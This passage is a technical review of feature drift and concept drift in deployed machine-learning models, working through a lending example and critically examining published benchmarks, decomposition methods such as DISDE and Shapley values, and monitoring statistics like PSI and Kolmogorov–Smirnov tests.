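In both case B and case C, the regret comes from high-debt borrowers. The old rule misclassifies 60 per cent of them and the best rule misclassifies 40 per cent, a difference of 0.2. Multiplying this difference by their share of borrowers gives a regret of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in case B and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 in case C. Feature drift alone caused no regret in case A, but adding it to concept drift in case C more than doubles the regret.

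*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows why regret can be a better basis for comparison than error when some conditions are noisier than others. In its example, one must choose a single estimate, 0.3 or 0.6, for a quantity that is always 0.1 under one distribution and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under another. The estimate 0.6 has the lower worst-case average squared error, 0.26 compared with 0.29. But 0.25 of the error under the second distribution is noise that no estimate can remove. Regret excludes this noise because it measures how much larger an estimate's error is than that of the better estimate under the same distribution. By this measure 0.3 is better, with a worst-case regret of 0.03 compared with 0.21.

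However, low regret is not always desirable. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, two models have almost the same error, about 0.5, under one distribution, but errors of 0.9 and 0.4 under a second. Minimizing the worst regret selects the model with the error of 0.9, because it does very slightly better under the first distribution, where both models have their largest regret. Agarwal and Zhang concede that the other model is arguably the right choice.

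Regret also depends on how the lender counts mistakes. In case E, the rule has no regret when measured by error rate. But suppose the model gives scores of 0.1 and 0.7, which were the old default rates. The new rates are 0.15 and 0.9, so the scores are no longer calibrated. Their average squared error is 0.13, and correcting them would reduce it to 0.12. The best decision can change too. If a default costs the lender seven times as much as turning away a good customer, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk is above one in eight. Low-debt borrowers' risk has risen from 0.1 to 0.15, so the lender should now refuse them.

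Updating the scores in this way is called *recalibration*, and it usually takes fewer resources than training a new model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a system that chooses between the two. Its premise is that moderate shifts may mainly distort calibration, while severe ones may also make the model rank borrowers' risk incorrectly, which requires retraining. The system intervenes only when drift coincides with a measured loss of reliability. Its drift indicators compare the features in successive periods, so it would probably not respond to case E, where the features have not changed.

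### When the best model changes

In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder and colleagues examine how changes in the distribution, the best model and the deployed model's loss are related. They prove that concept drift occurs if and only if no single model stays close to the best one throughout, provided that the target has two classes, the loss is squared error and the models are flexible enough to approximate any continuous function.

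The proof uses the fact that the expected squared error of a score h(X) has two parts:

E[(h(X) − P(Y=1|X))²] + E[P(Y=1|X) × (1 − P(Y=1|X))]

The second part is the noise in the outcomes, which does not depend on the model. The first part is smallest when the score equals the true probability of default, so the best model is P(Y=1|X) and changes when that probability does. Case E therefore requires new scores. The rule can stay the same because the error rate depends only on which side of one half each probability lies.

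The result also fails if the models are too simple. Suppose high debt predicts default among employees, but low debt predicts it among business owners because banks refuse to lend to weak businesses. All past applicants were employees, and all current ones are business owners. The relation between an applicant's whole file and default is fixed, so this is covariate shift. But a linear model adds the same number of points for high debt whatever the applicant's occupation, so it cannot fit both groups. The best linear model for past applicants adds points for high debt, and the best one for current applicants subtracts them. Hinder and colleagues use this kind of pattern, known as the XOR problem, to prove that feature drift alone can change the best linear model. They also prove that it cannot change the best decision tree or nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past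 cases.

A decision tree can treat the two occupations separately, so one tree can fit both periods. But a tree trained only on employees would have no data about business owners to learn from. According to the paper, a lender with a flexible model can therefore keep its old data after feature drift, while a lender with a linear model may have to discard them.

Even when one model suits both periods, the lender may have chosen a different one. In an example adapted from the same paper, all low-debt borrowers repay, all high-debt borrowers default, and nobody has very high debt. A rule that flags both high and very high debt makes no errors, and neither does a rule that flags only high debt. Later, a third of borrowers have very high debt, and all of them default. The first rule still makes no errors, but the second is wrong about that third. Feature drift alone can therefore cause regret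 if it brings in inputs that the reference data did not cover.

The paper connects these results to training through *consistent* algorithms, which get arbitrarily close to the best model in their class given enough data. If no single model suits both periods, a consistent algorithm will produce a better model from new data than from old. If the best model is also unique, any two consistent algorithms for the same class of models benefit from retraining in the same situations.

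### When the loss changes

Many systems retrain a model when its error rises. Hinder and colleagues prove that this is justified if the training algorithm is consistent and the best possible loss is the same in both periods. This follows from the equation for regret, because the whole change in error is regret if the best possible error has not changed.

Without that condition, the change in loss is not a reliable sign of whether retraining would help. If the best possible loss has risen, an alarm may lead to pointless retraining. In one of the paper's examples, a model starts out perfect and then a third of the labels flip at random. Its error rises from 0 to one third, but no other model would do better. If the best possible loss has fallen, as in case F, there may be no alarm even though retraining would help. A lender can rarely check the condition in advance, because estimating the best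 possible loss usually means training a new model on current outcomes.

In the same paper, Hinder and colleagues used the datasets with artificial drift described earlier to train eight kinds of model on one distribution and test them on others, repeating the process 1,000 times. Feature drift and concept drift each significantly reduced accuracy for every model and dataset, except that the result was inconclusive for two linear models on one synthetic dataset with feature drift. The two kinds of drift together reduced accuracy more than feature drift alone.

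They then trained the models on data from both periods, which almost always gave better results than training on the old data alone. After concept drift, the mixed data gave worse results than data with no drift, because the data from the two periods contradicted each other. After feature drift, the same comparison was mostly inconclusive. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained most from the added data and linear models gained nothing, as the theory predicts. But the researchers created feature drift by dividing the input space into regions, so many test inputs were probably unlike any the models had trained on. This is a harsher test than case A, where only the proportions changed.

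In their survey, Hinder and colleagues call the connection between loss, model adaptation and concept drift "rather vague" and heavily dependent on the class of models. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) applies this to water networks, where engineers use changes in a model's loss to find leaks. A model that is too simple may miss the change a leak causes, and an irrelevant change may alter the loss when there is no leak. The paper recommends comparing the data directly, which makes sense when the goal is to find the change and nobody needs the model's predictions.

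### How much of the error comes from each drift?

In case C, the error rises from 0.14 to 0.35. How much of that rise we attribute to feature drift and how much to concept drift depends on which we apply first. Changing only the inputs (case A) or only the default rates (case B) raises the error to 0.20, so whichever kind of drift comes first accounts for 0.06 of the rise and the other accounts for 0.15.

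Each drift alone adds 0.06 to the error rate, but together they add 0.21. The extra 0.09 is the 0.3 rise in the share of high-debt borrowers multiplied by the 0.3 rise in the rule's error rate for them. It exists only because both changes happened, so assigning it to one of them is a matter of convention.

One convention is to fix the order of the changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) changes the inputs first. That order assigns 0.06 to feature drift and 0.15 to concept drift. The 0.15 is how much higher the error on today's borrowers is than it would be if the old default rates still applied.

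*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead averages each drift's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. In case C it assigns 0.105 to each drift. The shares always add up to the total change, and a distribution that has not changed gets a share of zero.

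Averaging still requires a choice of which distributions to count as the players. In the earlier example of label shift, the overall default rate rose to 40 per cent and the rule's error rose from 0.14 to 0.19. If the players are P(Y) and P(X|Y), the whole rise in error is attributed to P(Y), since P(X|Y) has not changed. If they are P(X) and P(Y|X), both have changed, and the effect of feature drift depends on the order. It adds 0.020 to the error if it comes first but subtracts 0.005 if it comes second. This is because, once P(Y|X) has changed, the rule makes more mistakes about low-debt borrowers than high-debt ones, so a larger share of high-debt borrowers reduces the error.

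Zhang and colleagues choose the players from a causal graph, which the user has to supply. They show that the data alone may not be enough. In their example, a model's loss rises by the same amount whether X causes Y and the average of X has changed, or Y causes X and the average of Y has changed. Their method also assumes that the user has observed every variable in the graph. The hidden variable in the recession example would violate this assumption.

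### Comparing the two periods on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by introducing a third distribution of inputs. Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), compares the old and new relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. The shared distribution S(x) is proportional to

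P₀(x) × P₁(x) / [P₀(x) + P₁(x)]

This is large where both probabilities are large and zero where either is zero. In case C it is 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.308 at low debt and 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.143 at high debt. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.683 and 0.317. The method then moves from the reference period to the current one in three steps:

| Inputs | Default rates | Error of the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
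| Reference | Reference | 0.1400 | |
| Shared | Reference | 0.1634 | +0.0234 |
| Shared | Current | 0.2585 | +0.0951 |
| Current | Current | 0.3500 | +0.0915 |

The middle change, 0.0951, is due to concept drift, because only the default rates differ between those two rows. The first and last changes are due to feature drift. The first reflects familiar but harder-to-predict cases becoming more common, and the last reflects cases that are common now but were rare or absent in the reference period. Cai and colleagues say the boundary between these two groups of cases can be somewhat arbitrary.

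The shared distribution is also a convention. They mention an alternative proportional to the smaller of P₀(x) and P₁(x), and report that the choice made little difference to their qualitative conclusions. In case C, every method gives a concept-drift part equal to the 0.3 rise in the error rate for high-debt borrowers multiplied by some share of those borrowers. The methods differ only in the share they use:

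| Method | Share of high-debt borrowers used | Concept-drift part | Feature-drift part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rates change first | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| DISDE, using the smaller probability | 0.286 | 0.086 | 0.124 |
| DISDE, standard form | 0.317 | 0.095 | 0.115 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.350 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Inputs change first | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.060 |

With many inputs, nobody can calculate the shared distribution by hand. DISDE estimates it as follows:

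1. Pool the inputs from the two periods and train a classifier to predict which period each record came from. With equal numbers of records, an ideal classifier in case C would give a high-debt record a probability of 0.714 of being current, and a low-debt record 0.385.
2. Weight each reference record by its probability of being current, and each current record by its probability of being from the reference period. Records that clearly belong to one period get little weight.
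3. Calculate the model's weighted average loss in each period. These are the two middle errors in the table of steps.
4. Calculate the ordinary average losses in the two periods, and take the differences between successive values.

If the periods contribute unequal numbers of records, the weights need adjusting. With equal numbers, the weights cannot exceed 1. Ordinary reweighting instead uses the ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x), which can be enormous for inputs that were rare in the reference period, so a few records from that period can dominate the result.

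The method needs outcomes from both periods, so label delay affects it. It also needs some overlap between the two input distributions and a classifier whose probabilities are accurate. An overconfident classifier would give too little weight to the shared cases, so the concept-drift part would be estimated from few records. Cai and colleagues give conditions under which the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, and recommend repeatedly resampling the data to calculate confidence intervals. The loss must be an average over individual records, which rules out measures such as the F1 score.

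Inputs that occur in only one period get no weight in the middle step. Suppose 10 per cent of current borrowers have very high debt, a level nobody had before, and 80 per cent of them repay. Low debt still accounts for 80 per cent of borrowers and high debt for 10 per cent, with the old default rates. A rule that flags everyone with high or very high debt has an error of 0.19, up from 0.14. DISDE gives −0.011 for the first step, 0 for the second and 0.061 for the third. It counts the rule's mistakes about borrowers with very high debt as an effect of feature drift because there is no earlier default rate to compare with theirs.

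Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the old data if the first part is large, collecting new outcomes or missing features if the second is, and gathering examples of the newer cases if the third is. These suggestions are based on error, and following them may not reduce regret. In case A, DISDE assigns 0.023 to the first part and 0.037 to the third, but the old rule is already the best one, so neither reweighting nor more examples would improve it. In case B, the concept-drift part is 0.06, and a new rule could recover only 0.04 of it.

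Concept drift can also raise a model's error in one group and lower it in another, leaving the average unchanged. In case E, the concept-drift part is zero because the rule's error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent for low-debt borrowers and fell from 30 to 10 per cent for high-debt ones. Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT to find groups that the average hides in this way. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest increase in loss that matter. SHIFT then tests whether feature drift or concept drift has caused a larger increase in any group of at least that size. If the user sets the smallest increase at three percentage points and there is enough data, SHIFT should detect the five-point increase among low-debt borrowers in case E.

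If SHIFT detects such a group, it runs a second round of tests to find small sets of variables that could explain the change. It rules out a set only if the data contradict that explanation. A small sample may rule out very few sets, so the lender could be left with many to investigate.

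## What measurements on real data show

Any amount of feature drift can in principle occur with almost any amount of concept drift, so only measurements can show which combinations are common. There is fairly good evidence that both usually occur when a model trained in one place is used in another, at least for tabular data about people. The main attempts to compare their sizes leave it largely unclear whether larger changes in the inputs tend to come with larger changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, because concept drift is hard to estimate and researchers mostly study shifts they already know to be harmful.

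### Eight datasets with an estimate of each drift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 prediction tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. In each task, a model learns from some groups of people or institutions and is then tested on a different group. Reddy and colleagues estimated feature drift and concept drift in bits for eight of these tasks, using the additive measure of Federici and colleagues. They sampled up to 20,000 test records from the groups used for training and up to 20,000 from the new group.

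| Task | What separates the two sides | Feature drift | Concept drift | Highest possible concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | race | 0.022 | 2.132 | 0.61 |
| Hypertension | body-mass index | 0.037 | 1.883 | 1.00 |
| Hospital readmission | source of admission | 0.097 | 2.032 | 0.99 |
| Food stamps | region | 0.108 | 2.118 | 0.73 |
| Unemployment | education | 0.114 | 2.010 | 0.26 |
| Income | region | 0.147 | 2.059 | 0.94 |
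| Public health insurance | disability | 0.222 | 1.945 | 0.99 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | school | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.99 |

At face value, all eight tasks have both kinds of drift, and tasks with more feature drift tend to have less concept drift. Diabetes has the least feature drift and the most concept drift, while ASSISTments has the most feature drift and the least concept drift. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the tasks on the two measures, is −0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. With only eight tasks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in five.

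The concept drift figures cannot be right, however. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information, and less if one answer is rare, so it cannot provide more than that about which side a record came from. The last column gives this limit, calculated from the shares of positive outcomes that Gardner and colleagues published and assuming equal numbers of records from the two sides. Seven of the eight estimates exceed it, and the one for unemployment is almost eight times the limit. A likely reason is that the software estimates information from the distances between neighbouring records, a method that suits continuous quantities better than outcomes with only two values.

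Reddy and colleagues repeated the estimates on ten random subsets of each dataset and found that every average differed significantly from zero. But repetition reveals only random error, not bias, which could shift every estimate in the same direction. A more useful check would be to shuffle the labels that record which side each case came from. This removes all drift, so an estimator that still returned about 2 bits would be measuring something else.

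The other columns of their table provide another check. Joint drift is the same whichever way we factor the distribution, so the chain rule requires that

I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E)

For diabetes, the published figures on the right-hand side of the equation give a concept drift of 0.048 + 0.032 − 0.022 = 0.058 bits, but the published value is 2.132 bits. Over all eight tasks, the same calculation gives concept drifts between 0.02 and 0.42 bits, which have a rank correlation of +0.48 with feature drift.

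Even this calculation is unreliable, because the figures for I(Y;E), the change in P(Y), appear to be plain differences in the share of positive outcomes rather than mutual information in bits. In the insurance task, that share is 22.4 per cent on one side and 63.6 per cent on the other. The difference, 0.412, is exactly the figure Reddy and colleagues give, while the mutual information would be 0.129 bits. Seven of their eight figures match the plain difference to within 0.002. If we substitute the correct values, the rank correlation is +0.43 with equal numbers of records from each side, but about −0.1 if we allow for the smaller samples available for hospital readmission and ASSISTments, so the data do not determine even its sign.

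The results still show joint drift in all eight tasks, because the share of positive outcomes, P(Y), differs between the two sides by far more than sampling error could explain. The feature drift figures are within the possible range, and people who differ in region or education almost certainly differ in other recorded ways too. But the differences in P(Y) do not prove concept drift, because the estimated feature drift is large enough to account for them in all eight tasks.

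### A correlation of 0.99

Gardner and colleagues compared the two drifts over all 15 tasks and reported a correlation of 0.99. They measured feature drift with a distance based on optimal transport. For concept drift, they trained a neural network on data from one side of the shift, fed it inputs from both sides, and compared the distributions of its internal activations.

The second measure uses no outcomes from the new data. Reversing every outcome there would change neither the activations nor the measured "concept shift". Like the first, it measures change in the inputs, so a strong correlation between the two is unsurprising. In their main text, Gardner and colleagues more accurately describe the result as a link between changes in P(X) and changes in the model's predictions. They also call it exploratory and say that their measures only approximate the true shifts.

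The correlation of 0.99 also depends heavily on two tasks that use intensive-care records. Both have values above 40 billion on both measures, while no other task exceeds 44,000 on the first or 14 million on the second. Without these two tasks, the correlation is −0.13. The rank correlation, which extreme values affect much less, is 0.84 over all 15 tasks.

Neither measure was clearly related to the models' loss of accuracy, but the change in the share of positive outcomes was, with a correlation of about 0.7. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, as one task, on home-equity loans, shows. The models were trained on applicants whom an outside risk score rated as safer and then tested on riskier ones. The share who fell at least 90 days behind on a payment was 25.5 per cent in the first group and 56.9 per cent in the second. A model that predicted that nobody falls behind would therefore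 have an accuracy of 74.5 per cent in the first group and 43.1 per cent in the second, and eight of the twelve methods tested had exactly these accuracies.

Such a model loses 31 points of accuracy whether the mix of applicants has changed or applicants with the same file have become riskier. The same happened in a hospital task on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The accuracy of nearly every method fell from 98.8 to 92.5 per cent, which a model would get by never predicting sepsis. A large loss of accuracy in these tasks is therefore not evidence of one kind of drift over the other.

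### How much of the lost accuracy comes from concept drift

Liu and colleagues used outcomes from both the old and the new conditions. Their collection, WhyShift, contains census data from US states and traffic data from US states and several cities. For each shift, they took the best model from XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, and used Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE, to divide its loss of accuracy into a feature-drift part and a concept-drift part. They also trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each to see how well a model's accuracy in the old conditions predicts its accuracy in the new ones. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line fitted to the results explains.

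| Prediction and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to concept drift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| High income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Recent change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
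| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| High income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by drawing more young people for the training data and more older people for the test data. Age is one of the inputs, so this sampling leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and DISDE correctly attributed none of the loss to concept drift. This correct result makes the other rows more credible. In five of the six natural shifts, both drifts contributed to the loss, and concept drift contributed more than feature drift in every shift between places.

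These are shares of lost accuracy, though, so they are a poor guide to how large each drift was. The 100 per cent for taxis means that the difference in the mix of journeys between New York and Bogotá had no net effect on this model's accuracy, not that the two cities have the same mix. Across the six natural shifts, concept drift lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 16.1 points, and feature drift by between 0 and 8.6. The correlation between the two losses is −0.17, which is negligible with so few cases.

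Earlier research, mostly on images, found that models that are more accurate in the old conditions are also more accurate in the new ones, and that the relationship is nearly linear. Liu and colleagues conclude that this pattern breaks down under concept drift. R² is highest in the two shifts where feature drift dominates, but among the other five it does not fall as the share of concept drift rises. Of those five, the taxi data have the highest share and the highest R², and the accident data have the lowest of both. The contrast therefore depends on the two shifts dominated by feature drift, one of which is artificial.

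Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between old and new accuracy across all their tasks and methods. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, because some tasks are easier than others on both old and new data, and pooling such tasks produces a correlation by itself.

### How many shifts does concept drift dominate?

Liu and colleagues also ran the decomposition on many more pairs of places and periods. In their introduction, they state that accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs and that concept drift was the main cause in 80 per cent of them. Later, they say concept drift caused over half the loss in 87.2 per cent of the 169 pairs, and over 60 per cent of the loss in 70.2 per cent. If "main cause" means more than half the loss, the 80 and 87.2 per cent figures conflict.

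The number 169 is also doubtful. The six natural settings contain 50, 50, 50, 13, 3 and 3 possible pairs, which add up to 169, so this appears to be the number of all pairs. At least one of them, New York in 2010 and 2017, lost only 6.4 points. Neither 87.2 nor 70.2 per cent of 169 is a whole number of pairs, but both percentages fit a total of 47 (41 and 33 pairs) or a multiple of 47. The result may come from far fewer than 169 shifts, though concept drift still dominates a large majority of them under any of these readings.

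### Why the choice of shifts matters

Requiring an 8-point drop in performance biases the sample towards concept drift. In the loan example, concept drift can raise the rule's error rate to 1, but feature drift alone can raise it no higher than 0.30, the rate for high-debt borrowers, unless new kinds of borrower appear. The requirement also excludes shifts like case D, in which feature drift made the model more accurate. Liu and colleagues' claim that changes in P(Y|X) are "most prevalent" therefore applies only to shifts that cause a large drop in performance.

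Selection can also create a correlation between independent losses. Suppose the loss from feature drift and the loss from concept drift are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10 points. If a researcher keeps only shifts with a total loss of at least 10 points, six of the nine possible combinations remain, and the correlation falls from 0 to −0.5. This happens because a shift with little loss from one drift is kept only if it has a large loss from the other.

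TableShift selected its tasks in a similar way. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where the accuracy of well-tuned models changed by a statistically significant amount under the shift. When there was no obvious way to divide the data, they tried holding out each group in turn and chose a division that produced the largest drop in accuracy. This is sensible for testing whether a method can withstand harmful shifts. But the selection might also create a negative correlation between the two drifts that is absent from shifts in general, even if both drifts were estimated perfectly.

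How serious concept drift appears also depends on how the data are divided. Liu and colleagues examined five older benchmarks that simulate shifts between demographic groups, for example by training on white men and testing on non-white women. The old model was nearly as good for the new group as a model trained on that group, so its regret was small. They took this as a sign that P(Y|X) differs little between such groups, although small regret does not rule out concept drift, as case E showed. Someone who studied only these benchmarks would probably conclude that concept drift is a minor problem, the opposite of what moves between states suggest.

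A lender that stays in one country faces changes over time, and WhyShift offers much less evidence about these. Only one of its seven selected shifts is between two periods, and it is the only natural shift in which feature drift caused most of the performance loss. That may be because people in one state continue to live under broadly the same economy and laws. But the comparison covers only one state and one prediction task, so it is weak evidence for a general pattern.

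### Following drift over time

Webb and colleagues drew "drift maps", which plot the size of each change from day to day. One of their datasets records electricity prices and demand in New South Wales and Victoria, and the power transferred between the two states, every half hour from May 1996 to December 1998. The outcome is whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. For each day, they compared the 30 days before it with the 30 days after.

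Feature drift jumped on 2 May 1997, when a trial of a national electricity market began. Until then, three of the five inputs had been constant in the data. The change in P(X|Y) closely followed the change in P(X), and P(Y) changed little. Webb and colleagues conclude that the inputs drifted in much the same way whether the price rose or fell.

This pattern could reflect covariate shift, but case C of the loan example produces it too. In that case, P(X) changes by 0.30, P(X|Y) by 0.29 on average and P(Y) by only 0.03, yet the default rate among high-debt borrowers falls from 70 to 40 per cent. To distinguish the two, one would have to plot the change in P(Y|X), which posterior drift measures. *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, the journal version of the work by Webb, Lee and colleagues, recommends mapping posterior drift alongside the other measures, but its maps of the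 electricity data omit it.

The electricity data are an awkward test for two more reasons. First, the outcome compares each price with a recent average, so P(Y) will stay fairly stable even if prices double, and we can infer little from its stability. Second, the Victorian price took only one value before the market opened, so most later inputs have no earlier counterpart, and the old P(Y|X) is undefined for them.

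A second, more informative dataset covers about four weeks of airline flights, and the outcome is whether a flight arrived on time. Webb and colleagues compared successive weeks and found that the mix of flights hardly changed at first, while the share arriving on time changed substantially. Later, the mix changed sharply, but the share arriving on time hardly changed.

Concept drift probably occurred in the early weeks, when punctuality changed substantially but the mix of flights barely changed. If flights of each kind had stayed as punctual as before, the overall share arriving on time could not have changed by more than the total variation distance between the two mixes, which was small. The later weeks are ambiguous. The new mix of flights may have been just as punctual as the old one, or the change in the mix may have been offset by a change in how punctual each kind of flight was.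 An alarm for feature drift would have gone off in the later weeks and missed the probable concept drift in the early ones.

The drift measured depended heavily on the period of comparison. From day to day, the mix of flights changed most going into and through the weekend, mainly in the time of day they operated. From week to week, the largest changes were in the airports and the lengths of the flights. A lender that compares months may likewise see a different kind of drift from one that compares years. The flight data have no dates, so Webb and colleagues could only guess that weather or public holidays disturbed the weekly pattern after the first fortnight.

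### Do stable inputs lead to better predictions later?

In some studies of deployed systems, researchers have tested whether a model that relies on stable inputs stays accurate for longer. Network security is a hard case because attackers deliberately change their methods. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on UGR16, a public collection of network traffic, in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*.

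Each feature received a stability score before any detector was trained. The score combines how far the feature moves from one step to the next with how far it has moved from its starting point, so that a feature that drifts slowly and steadily is not scored as stable. Some features came from the ordinary traffic records, and others described the pattern of connections, such as how machines cluster. The reasoning for using the connection features is that an attacker who scans a network must contact many machines, whatever else about the traffic changes.

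In the last test period of one scenario, detectors that used the most stable features scored 0.60 on the study's measure of retained performance. Those that used the features of machine groups scored 0.52, and those that used the ordinary records scored 0.38. Detectors whose features drifted less were therefore better at detection later on. This is consistent with both drifts having a common cause, since a new attack method changes both the traffic and what a given traffic pattern means. But the feature sets also differ in how much they reveal about attacks, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this difference from the effect of stability.

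Michel and colleagues go further and call feature drift the measurable manifestation of concept drift. They also state that drift can invalidate a model without changing the observed data, which would leave nothing to measure in the features. An attacker who learned to imitate normal traffic would come close to causing this kind of drift. They cite a review of intrusion detection that describes the overlap between feature drift and concept drift as a blind spot of the field.

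Dasari's payment data and Sanderink's stock-market data showed no such clear link. A link that holds for one kind of attack or market may not hold for another, so a lender would need to test it on its own records.

### Images and tables

Research on images has mostly concerned feature drift. Zeng and colleagues note that most methods for handling distribution shift address changes in P(X) in image data, and that these methods have worked poorly on real shifts in tabular data. Besides missing variables, Liu and colleagues give another reason why concept drift may be rarer in images, which is that people usually label an image by looking at it. A photograph of a cat gets the label "cat" whether taken in California or Puerto Rico, so P(Y|X) can hardly change unless the labelling is careless or its rules change.

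If this is right, a benchmark of labelled photographs could contain a lot of feature drift and almost no concept drift, and the sizes of the two would be unrelated. But the contrast between photographs and tabular data is still a conjecture, because WhyShift contains no images and none of these studies applied the same measure to both.

The more important difference may be where the label comes from. The third dataset of Webb and colleagues consists of 15 satellite images of French farmland and other land from 2013, and one land-use map for the whole year. Each point on the ground keeps its label while its colour changes with the seasons. Bare brown soil in May and in November may indicate different crops, so P(Y|X) can change for the same input, even though the data are images and nobody has mislabelled anything. In medicine, a chest X-ray that a radiologist labels from the picture alone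 is like the photograph of the cat. If the label is instead the patient's diagnosis six months later, the X-ray is more like the lender's credit file, because much of what determines the outcome is not in the picture.

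## Signals available without labels

While the lender waits for outcomes, it has only the applications and the model's scores. Signals calculated from these cannot detect pure concept drift, but they differ in which input changes they respond to and how often they raise false alarms.

### One feature at a time

The simplest monitors compare each feature's current distribution with its reference distribution. Lenders often use the *population stability index* (PSI). One sorts the feature's values into bins, finds the share of records in each bin in the two periods, p₀ and p₁, and calculates

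PSI = Σ (p₁ − p₀) × ln(p₁/p₀)

In case A, where the share of high-debt borrowers rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the index is 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.2) − 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.42. By convention, anything above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that this threshold has no theoretical grounding. It can also raise false alarms and miss real problems. In case D, where the high-debt share falls to 0.05, the index is 0.23 and raises an alarm, although the model's error has fallen. In case B, the index is 0, although the error has risen. In the recession example, it is only 0.11, despite the large rise in default rates.

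The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of records at or below each value of the feature in the two periods. Its distance is the largest difference between those shares. For an input with two values, the distance is the change in the high-debt share, which is 0.3 in case A and 0 in case B. With n records in each period, the distance is significant at 5 per cent if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.136 for 200 records and 0.006 for 100,000. A lender with 100,000 records in each period would therefore get an alarm if the high-debt share went from 20 to 20.7 per cent, a change that adds less than 0.002 to the error rate.

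The stability index has the opposite problem. Its threshold is the same for every sample size, so small samples can cause false alarms. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the index for a feature with k bins averages about (k − 1)/n, where n is the number of current records. With ten bins and 50 records, the average is 0.18, so chance alone often pushes the index past the threshold of 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than one with 250.

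Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. Fifty independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.1 per cent, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to 5 per cent or less. It also makes each test less sensitive. With 200 records per period, the smallest significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance rises from 0.136 to 0.195. With 100,000 records, it rises only from 0.006 to 0.009, so the correction does little to reduce alarms about trivial changes at a large lender.

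Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it. The counts are also surprisingly low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level should produce an alarm on about 15 days in 30, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test produced fewer than one. The software may already have applied a correction.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) checked 22 features at each step, and sporadic alerts appeared before any drift had begun. The alerts did not become more common as the drift grew, even though the classifier's precision (the share of flagged cases that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

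### All the features together

Tests on single features miss changes in how features vary together. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a *kernel*, a function that gives each pair of records a similarity between 0 and 1. The squared discrepancy is

average similarity among old records + average similarity among new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new

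If two borrowers have similarity 1 when their debt levels match and 0 otherwise, the statistic in case A is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. One can test significance by shuffling the records between the two periods many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a larger value. The calculation uses every pair of records, so it is slow for large samples.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) usually compares numerical data with a kernel that makes similarity fall with distance. The result depends on how quickly similarity falls and on the units of each feature. In Singh's tests, MMD with default settings almost never detected shifts of up to 20 years in age, perhaps because the other 13 features, some on much larger numeric scales, dominated the distances.

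Another approach, which practitioners call *adversarial validation*, is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as DISDE does, and measure its AUROC on held-out records. The best possible classifier achieves 0.65 in case A, where it can do no better than label high-debt borrowers as new, and 0.575 in case D. Singh's alarm threshold of 0.6 would therefore trigger an alarm in case A but not in case D, where the stability index did trigger one. With enough data, the classifier can detect any pattern it is flexible enough to learn, and inspecting it may reveal which features have moved.

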